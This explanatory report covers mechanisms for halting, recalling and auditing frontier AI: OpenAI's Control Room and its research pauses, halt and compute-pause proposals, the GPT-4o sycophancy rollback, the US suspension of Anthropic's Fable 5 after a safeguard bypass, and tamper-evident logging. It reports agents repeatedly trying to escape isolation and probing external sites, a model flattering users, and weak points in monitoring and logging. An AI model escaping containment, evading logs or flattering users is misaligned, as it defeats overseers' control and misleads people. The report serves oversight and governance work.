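OpenAI announced Control Room, its central halt system for research, in November 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how it fits with the company's other safeguards. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document. The company therefore relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, and its strongest models keep testing the isolation by trying to break out.

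Control Room can stop even a research program that has no working stop function of its own, because it blocks the model's output. The system now covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced ("frontier") models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down a model in public services such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, so they cover only carrying out the halt. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes in OpenAI's August rules, the agent would have just over an hour before it stopped, and the halt would account for about 1% of that time. In the September incident, a 35-second halt right after the acknowledgement would have cut the total from about 2 hours 48 minutes to less than 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection and human response.

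OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero. The delay matters most when software also makes the decision to stop a job. For example, if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages the security team and is meant to stop the job automatically. The delay also matters more when more agents are running. OpenAI assigned 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In 35 seconds, that many agents do a combined 97 hours of work, approximately.

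The halt system itself can fail. OpenAI runs hundreds of computer clusters, each with a control plane that administers the cluster and a data plane that does the work, including inference. A stop order sent through the control plane won't arrive if the control plane is down. Control Room avoids this problem because requests fail by default.

A fault in a halt system can stop everything, a drawback it shares with expiring chip licences. In December 2024, OpenAI rolled out new software for collecting measurements across its clusters, intending to make its systems more reliable, and the change degraded or cut off all its services for more than four hours. Control Room covers only research, so a similar fault there should not affect the public, but one in a halt system for public services would. That risk should be counted among the drawbacks of holding a latent option, even if nobody ever orders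 a halt.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

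On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains models by trial and reward, and gives agents much of their practice with tools. The largest planned run remained on hold while OpenAI trained smaller models and studied their behaviour. Many jobs involving Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking ability, were also waiting for more secure environments, and safety research had priority. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

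The second pause, which followed the DNS escape, lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training, evaluations and tool use by the most capable models. During that time, OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

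OpenAI is also trying to formalise the conditions for a restart. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September pause, recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI considers safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

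These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop training for a week or two and start again. They are much weaker evidence that it could do the same with a service people depend on, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid interface for other companies' software kept running throughout September. OpenAI also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. A halt that a government ordered against the company's wishes would be harder in nearly every way.

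### From one company to a whole industry

OpenAI can stop its research jobs because it has a list of them and runs the software they depend on. Nobody has such a list for the whole industry. A government that wanted to halt every large training run would have to find out which companies were running them, where the machines were and who was renting them. It would need each company to obey, or someone else with access to the machines to stop the run. It would also need a way to check that the runs had stopped in countries that might not let its inspectors in.

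Pausing alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but agreeing with competitors to pause may break competition law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought a consensus might be difficult to reach. Altman had also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reports that his support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Anthropic paused non-essential training after its own incidents. Separate pauses like this avoid the legal problem, but each company can end its own at any time.

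Governments could give companies legal protection and require everyone to stop together. OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. But in September, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", just after he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

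### Which parts of a wider halt exist

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, is the most detailed inventory of what a wider halt would need. It sorts 35 interventions into six groups: locating chips, controlling their manufacture, monitoring how people use them, monitoring developers in other ways, limiting the spread of models and restricting research. It also grades how ready the technology is for each.

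| Readiness | Interventions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technological hurdles | 15 | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; monitoring or restricting jobs at the data centre; shutting chip factories |
| Medium: significant effort needed | 12 | Moving AI chips into declared data centres; securing weights against theft; defining dangerous levels of capability; making chips that can only run models |
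| Low: no working prototype, or important details undefined | 8 | Chips that report their own location; monitoring jobs through software; controlling consumer computers; models that run only on particular hardware |

The grades are preliminary estimates by people who favour a halt, and they cover only the technology. Closing a chip factory gets a high grade because it needs no new technology and outsiders could verify it by satellite, but the owner and its government would fight it. Software monitoring gets a low grade because software is easier to subvert than physical controls, and an inspector might face a company that wants to hide something. OpenAI already monitors its own jobs with software, but it wants that monitoring to work.

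The paper gives no lead times, but the grades suggest a rough order. A government could probably start inspecting data centres within months of getting the legal authority. Moving chips into declared sites would take longer, because the sites have to be built. Controls inside the chips would take longest, because the designs have to be finished and then enough new chips sold. Tracking chip shipments is ready and urgent, according to the paper, because it gets harder with every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded. It also helps with nearly everything else, because inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about.

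The controls a government needs also depend on when it acts. The paper distinguishes restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Limits on large training runs may be enough before a dangerous model exists, but afterwards they come too late, and somebody has to control the machines that run it.

One plan in the paper, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments act only after serious harm, starting with an emergency shutdown and then monitoring AI chips worldwide. It needs a lot of equipment when there is no time to build any. Another plan, the "Chip Production Moratorium", would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. It needs much less monitoring, because rival states could easily check that advanced factories were idle. But existing chips would keep running, so the moratorium would do little against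 an agent that has already escaped. It also can't be held in reserve, because it would restrict manufacturers from the first day.

### A pause button for training runs

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a second design, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. They chose computing because officials can measure it before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

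FLOP counts the calculations in a training run, and FLOPS counts how many calculations a machine can do per second. The report mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster as figures from regulatory proposals. A cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, at full speed, and in less than three days at 40% of full speed. A yearly audit could therefore lead to a penalty, but it would come too late to stop the run. The run could be stopped in time only if the limit worked automatically or officials knew about the run before it started.

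The design has technical, tracking and legal parts, and Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that it would fail if any one were missing. They compare it to taxation, in which legislators define what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts later. A pause would similarly need published limits, controls that block most violations in advance, and inspections to catch the rest. Auditors would need a clear limit to check against, and without audits people would be tempted to break it quietly.

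A fixed limit would also weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a training run just under the limit would produce a model that once took eight times as much computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using broad tests of ability to see how far efficiency has improved.

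The Pause Button would limit the size of training runs, not what agents do, so it would do little about the incidents of 2026 unless they involved runs above the limit. Despite the name, its chip licences, production quotas and identity checks on customers would operate every day, whether or not anyone had declared a pause. The tracking system comes closest to a capability held in reserve, because it could record where chips are without limiting their use. The design doesn't independently support the MIRI inventory, because most of the design's mechanisms come from earlier work that Scher co-wrote. Both papers acknowledge that important hardware controls aren't ready.

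### If nobody builds any of it

An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists some options that responders would still have in an emergency. If a dangerous system is running only in data centres, shutting it down is fairly simple once someone has found it. Responders might trace it through its internet address, much as police trace other online activity. To keep it from spreading, cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could demand proof that their customers are real people. Even this improvised response depends on preparation, because a bank can't quickly check the identity of all its customers.

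According to the appendix, it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically possible if copies are running on many personal computers. The remaining ideas include widespread cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a large area, and cutting parts of the electricity grid. The paper presents these as subjects for research, not as plans. All of them would also damage things people would need to recover, such as hospital computers. This fits the view of RAND's Michael Vermeer that a worldwide cutoff is close to impossible.

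### Making a halt affordable

A working off switch is of little use if a halt would be too expensive to order. Suppose an immediate halt would cost customers $20 million, and would prevent $100 million of damage if the monitoring alert that prompted it is real. Officials who weigh only these amounts should order the halt when the chance that the alert is real is above 20%. If customers have a fallback that cuts their losses to $4 million, that threshold drops to 4%. Early alerts are often uncertain, so the fallback might determine whether anyone acts in time.

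The fallback for a halted model can be an older model, another company's model, ordinary software or people. An older model is the easiest, because the developer can route requests to it without asking customers to change anything. It must not share the problem that caused the halt, and the developer has to keep it ready to run, because a halt is more expensive without it.

Switching to another company requires spare capacity, which is scarce. In September, heavy use of Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui. Suppose a developer that serves 40% of all requests has to stop, and its competitors can each take on 20% more than they already serve. They would absorb only 30% of the displaced requests. Someone would have to decide whether a hospital or a homework app gets the remaining capacity,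 and it would be much better to decide in advance.

An industry-wide halt would stop the competitors as well, so customers would have to rely on exempt models, ordinary software and people who still know how to do the work. The MIRI paper recommends that systems such as power grids, stock markets and supply chains have fail-safe mechanisms to limit the damage if AI causes them to fail. These mechanisms would also help if the AI those systems depend on suddenly became unavailable.

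Staff forget how to do work that they have left to software for years, and a company may have dismissed the people who once did it. The company's ability to work without the AI system can therefore decay even while the mechanism for stopping the system still works. The company could check for this by moving a small share of its work to the fallback for a day each month. The test would cost something, but it would also help estimate the cost of a halt, which the person deciding whether to order one will need to know.

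## Withdrawing a model after release

A developer can stop its own research jobs because it controls them. After it releases a model, other companies build products on it, and some may hold copies. Whether the developer can then recall the model depends mainly on who has the weights.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and answer customers' requests over the internet. Others license a model to run on the customer's machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

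| How the developer releases the model | What it can withdraw | How fast | What it has to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves it from its own machines | All access, one customer's access or a single feature | Minutes to about a day | An older version kept ready, a staged rollout, customer contacts |
| Licenses it to run on customers' machines | The right to use it, and the working copy if that needs a renewable key | Days to weeks, depending on the key or the customer | Recall terms in the contract, expiring keys, a way to check deletion |
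| Publishes the weights | The official download and future updates | Hours for the download, never for existing copies | Thorough testing before publication, because little helps afterwards |

### Preparing customers for a recall

A developer can refuse requests to a model it serves without much technical difficulty, so most of the preparation concerns customers' software. A customer can pin a version of the model by naming that exact version in every request. Pinning protects the customer from unwelcome updates, but the customer's requests will fail if the developer withdraws that version. The customer can instead use an alias such as "latest", which the developer can point at any version. This lets the developer move everyone using the alias back to an older model overnight, but a faulty new version will also reach all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to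 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends checking aliases and fallback settings, because a company's software may be calling a model that nobody at the company chose.

A staged rollout gives the new model to a small share of users first. If 1% of users have it when a problem appears, the recall disturbs only that 1%. This works only if someone checks for problems between stages and is willing to stop the rollout.

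A licensed copy is harder to recall. A key the software must renew online every week works like an expiring chip licence, unless the customer has removed the check. A customer that runs the model on a network without internet access will probably want a key that lasts much longer. Without a key, the developer can only send a notice and ask for written confirmation that the customer has deleted the weights, which doesn't prove that no other copy exists. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises developers to keep control of access and take particular care with partners who hold the weights.

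### Why nobody can recall published weights

Published weights are a file, and a copy of the file works without contacting the developer. If 10,000 people download a model in its first week and the hosting site then deletes it, 10,000 copies remain, and any of their owners can put it back online. The developer can release a safer version or change the licence, but nobody has to install the new version, and people who intend to misuse the model will ignore the licence. O'Brien and colleagues leave models with published weights out of their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

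Partial measures can still slow the spread. Removing the download from a hosting site stops casual users who haven't made a copy. Cloud providers can drop the model from their catalogues and ban it in their terms of service, which matters most for very large models because few people own machines that can run them. But a customer who rents a server can upload the weights under another name, and providers generally don't inspect what customers run. These measures are probably worth taking if the danger comes from many careless users, but they would do much less against one determined group.

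Published weights can also force the recall of a different model. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and its users develop attacks that defeat the filters on a competitor's more capable model. Nobody can recall the leaked model, so the competitor has to withdraw its own.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The reversal is an example of a recall in which the developer serves the model itself and has an older version ready. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

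OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It then watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. By Tuesday the rollback had reached all free users but not yet all paying ones, according to a post by Sam Altman reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

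The quick change to the instructions gave users some relief before the full rollback was complete. Noticing the problem took longer than either fix. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group beforehand, but those users liked it, and the company had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It later promised to treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block a launch, and to add an optional early testing phase.

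This was about as easy as a recall can be, because users got back a model they had been using a week earlier, nobody lost service, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon got past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June.

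At 1 p.m. the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still online when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

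The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter. Anthropic also had to cut off customers who used the models through cloud companies. According to the British broadcaster LBC, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

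Developers normally retire models much more gradually than in the recall, which came three days after launch. AWS's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists an end-of-life date no earlier than June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number at roughly 100 US organisations. The letter also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and a developer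 writing in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working again on Amazon's cloud platform that day.

Anthropic returned the model with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on release protocols, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal.

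### Was the order justified?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but disagree about how dangerous the result was and whether Anthropic refused to act.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a credible partner had shown a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Axios, at least five other companies had also called officials about the model. The administration already distrusted Anthropic's handling of access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign organisation that officials linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

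Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

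Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test. The government published no technical finding. On the specific technique, the public evidence favours Anthropic. But the administration may have had a broader worry. Everyone involved regarded the unrestricted Mythos 5 as dangerous, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. One harmless gap could be a sign of worse ones, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a method that defeats all the safeguards. On that view, officials had reason to want more testing before hundreds of millions of people used the model. It's less clear why they needed it offline that evening, or why they took no action against GPT-5.5.

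The order's effect on safety is also doubtful. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, notes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released comparable models at about the same time, with weights that no American order could recall. Mozilla's Firefox team had used an early version of Mythos to fix 271 bugs in a single release. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Krikorian concedes that an export control can buy time. Open models with similar abilities shorten that time, and defenders lose a tool in the meantime.

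The legal basis is also disputed. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This rule fits model weights fairly well, but customers of a served model never receive the weights, so controlling only the weights would have left nearly all of them unaffected. To reach them, Commerce had to treat access to the running model as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

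Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If foreign users can copy a model's abilities that way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules on releases to foreigners exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled people can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the order is at least legally plausible, because a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

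### How a narrow order became a total one

Lutnick's letter addressed foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic didn't know the citizenship of the people who used Fable. It did know which organisations used Mythos, so it could make narrower recalls there. Some weeks earlier, it had quickly cut one global telecommunications company off from Mythos at the government's request, a source told Herrera and Nolan. The partial return on 26 June also worked from a list of organisations.

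Collecting passports would only partly solve this. Anthropic was already introducing identity checks for some users, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* explains that in most states a driver's licence doesn't show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get one. The checks had also alarmed users who did not want to give identity documents to a technology company. Many people also use a model through another firm's product, so its developer never learns who they are.

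If 100 million foreign users had tried to get in, a check that stopped 99% of them would still have let in a million. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so a cautious company might well have shut everyone out even with such a check.

A control limited to the dangerous uses would have been more useful. The government was worried about hacking, and Fable 5 could already pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had prepared an emergency setting that sent all programming work to the older model, it could have offered this on 12 June without disrupting people who used Fable 5 for translation or history essays. The improved classifier took about two weeks to build and test, but a cruder filter could have been ready in advance. It would have blocked a lot of legitimate programming, though less than the recall, which blocked all of it.

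Such a setting would not have satisfied Lutnick's order, which restricted people and not features. Officials therefore need to know which controls a company has before they write an order. They should also exempt the people who will repair the model, because, as Rozenshtein warned, barring foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The drawback of finer controls is that they make intervention politically easier and so probably more frequent. A government that has to switch off a product used by millions will face protests from its users. It will face far fewer if it can quietly exclude one customer or one nationality. A setting that turns off a feature for everybody is harder to abuse this way, which is another reason to build it first.

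### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a graduated approach three years before the order. They call their measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups:

- restrictions on particular users, through lists of who is blocked or who is allowed
- limits on how often people can use the model
- limits on its abilities or features, such as filtering its output
- bans on particular uses
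- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

A developer can combine usage limits with exemptions for approved customers. In one scenario, a company raises the number of requests that customers can make per hour, and people then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, once it has identified the culprits.

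The report also says that developers should decide in advance what thresholds trigger a correction and who has authority to order one, and agree on fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety. Contracts should allow the developer to impose corrections. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people might hold the power to stop a model, just as any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to halt it. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds continuous logging to the requirements.

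Developers now use many of these tools. Anthropic's removal of the telecommunications company was a user restriction, its approved list for Mythos 5 was an allowlist, and its classifier limits a capability. The report did not prompt all of these uses, since OpenAI had blocked users in Italy before it was published. The AI Kill Switch Act also provides for graduated measures.

Preparation has lagged behind the tools. In June 2026 the industry still had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right, and the two sides could at least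 have debated a specific score.

Spencer Fane found that many contracts did not cover the 18-day suspension, which was too long to treat as an ordinary outage and too short to justify ending the contract. The firm advises customers to negotiate notice of government action, help with moving to another model, and fees that fall the longer a suspension lasts. It also suggests asking vendors to show that a substitute works.

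## Keeping records that can be audited later

Anthropic found its three escapes from test environments by going back through old records. It could not have recovered those records if it had deleted them, and a log switched on a month late contains nothing about the month it missed. Timing matters less for a halt or a recall. A late halt still stops the system from then on, and a late recall still prevents further use of a hosted model.

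In the formula for the value of building early, e0 is the share of a loss that people can still avoid with a retrofit. It may be fairly high for a stop command, but for questions about the past it is close to zero, however long the warning. Some evidence does survive in invoices, emails and people's memories. It might show that a company trained a large model in March, but probably not which documents the company used. Missing logs caused similar trouble for investigators after the Athens wiretapping of 2004–05.

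### Hashes, chains and trees

Ordinary log files are easy to edit, and a company under suspicion has a motive to do so. The main protection is a hash, a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file contains a short note or a model's full weights.

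In a hash chain, each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. An outsider who holds only the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

Checking a chain is slow, though, because an auditor might have to recompute nearly a billion hashes to confirm that one early entry belongs to a log of a billion. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the program hashes each entry, combines the eight results into four, the four into two, and the two into a single hash called the root. An auditor who holds the root can check entry 3 using that entry and three hashes (those for entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8). If combining them gives the root, the entry belongs to the log.

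The proof that an entry belongs to the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is 960 bytes, and the auditor sees none of the other entries.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes recording every decision about an AI agent's actions in a log of this kind. Much of the infrastructure already exists. Certificate transparency, for example, records websites' security certificates in public logs.

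### Committing now and checking later

A published hash can serve as a commitment, a short string that commits someone to a piece of data without revealing it (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March 2027 and publishes one root hash that covers its training data, code, final weights and run logs. In 2030 people suspect that the training data included instructions for making a pathogen, which the developer had promised to leave out. The developer gives the data to an auditor, who recomputes the root hash. If the result matches the published hash, the data is exactly the same as in March 2027. Nobody outside the company had to see the data before the audit.

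If the dispute is about whether the data included a particular harmless document, the developer can reveal that document and its 30 hashes and keep everything else private. Proving that a document was absent is harder, because someone has to search the whole collection.

The developer must also keep the data, because an auditor can't check a commitment against deleted files. A hash hides data only if the data is too long or too random to guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that each message a model sends should contain at least ten tokens.

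In the example, the match proves that the developer had this data in March 2027, but not that the developer trained the model on it.

### Tying the records to the chips

The idea of auditing training runs through their chips largely starts with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under its proposal, software built into each AI chip would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and save a hash of the copy. The owner would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and some intermediate weights. Later, inspectors would pick chips at random, read the saved hashes and ask the owner for the transcript of the training run that produced each one.

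The training data and settings almost exactly determine the millions or billions of numbers that make up one chip's share of a large model. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could invent another training history that ends in the same numbers. Checking a transcript by repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors would need a less demanding test, which Shavit left as an open problem.

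Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip. Suppose a fraction q of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of those has a chance r of holding a snapshot from it. The chance of catching the run by inspecting s random chips is then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q·r)^s

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance r that a chip saves at least one in a month is about 95%. If a company with 100,000 chips used 1,000 of them for a month-long forbidden run, inspecting about 240 chips would give a 90% chance of finding it. If the company used only ten chips, inspectors would need to check about 24,000 for the same chance.

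Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors worldwide would have a 90% chance of finding any training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Based on Epoch AI's growth figures, the world probably passed that total in the autumn of 2026, so catching runs of that size would now take more inspectors. The largest runs have also grown, and they are easier to find because they use more chips.

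Shavit's design would also have to exempt some chips at first. Many older ones lack the necessary security features, and scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, which inspectors can't easily distinguish from AI training.

### Believing the hardware

All of this assumes that the chip ran the logging software. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what software or configuration it is running, is meant to provide evidence of that. A protected component hashes the software as the machine starts and signs the result with a secret key that the machine's owner can't read. The auditor then compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software.

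A related feature is the trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor where, according to *AI Identity* (2026), code is safe even from the hardware's owner. If a model runs there, an outsider can confirm that it produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this inference attestation.

Parts of this technology are already on sale. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which lets people compute on private data without exposing it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The three inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations, none of which had to reveal its data to the others.

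Ordinary customers can't yet get the same assurance from the big cloud services. *Beyond Training* reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested inference to the software that calls it, although both companies sell the underlying technology in other products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation strong enough for regulators still needs research and development.

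Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Rival states also have little reason to trust a signature from a chip if they distrust its maker. Adding separate guarantee processors to the chips would not remove this problem, because a government could distrust the maker of those processors too.

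### Who can open the records

The owner of a log can encrypt it so that it opens only when several key-holders agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. The secret key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each of five people receives a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one person alone cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. Replacing the line with a suitable curve raises the number of people needed to three or more.

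Suppose a developer, a regulator, a court, a research institute and a users' group each hold one share, and any three can open the log. If each has an independent 10% chance of losing its share, the chance that the log becomes unreadable is just under 1%. It would be 41% if all five shares were needed. The rule also protects against misuse. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request, the chance that at least three agree is also just under 1%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one government might put pressure on both the regulator and the court.

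Quantum Zeitgeist's *Ai's 'digital Fingerprint' Guarantees Results Are Auditable and Cannot Be Faked* describes a system that stores AI outputs in encrypted form. If someone challenges a result, the system releases a shared key and reruns the computation inside a trusted execution environment.

Another worry is that a service could disclose information to its provider without the user knowing. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a test of a service that must declare each disclosure in a signed record, visible to the user, before sending anything to the provider. During the test, the service sent the provider an investigation report. The text matched the signed record exactly, and both the user and the provider could read it along with the reason for the disclosure. The report also left out the secret information, but only because of how the model worded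 it. The record guarantees that users can see what the provider received, but not that the provider received only what it needed.

### Events that nobody logged

A tamper-evident log shows when somebody has altered an entry, but if staff start a training run and never log it, every hash still matches. Regular entries help a little, because an hour-long gap stands out in a log that should receive an entry every minute, but they can't reveal a job that never entered the logging system.

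*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the auditor's work into two tasks. The auditor checks that a company's declarations about its use of AI chips are true and that the declared uses follow the rules, and separately looks for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. The system is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because someone who wants to hide a violation will do so where detection is least likely.

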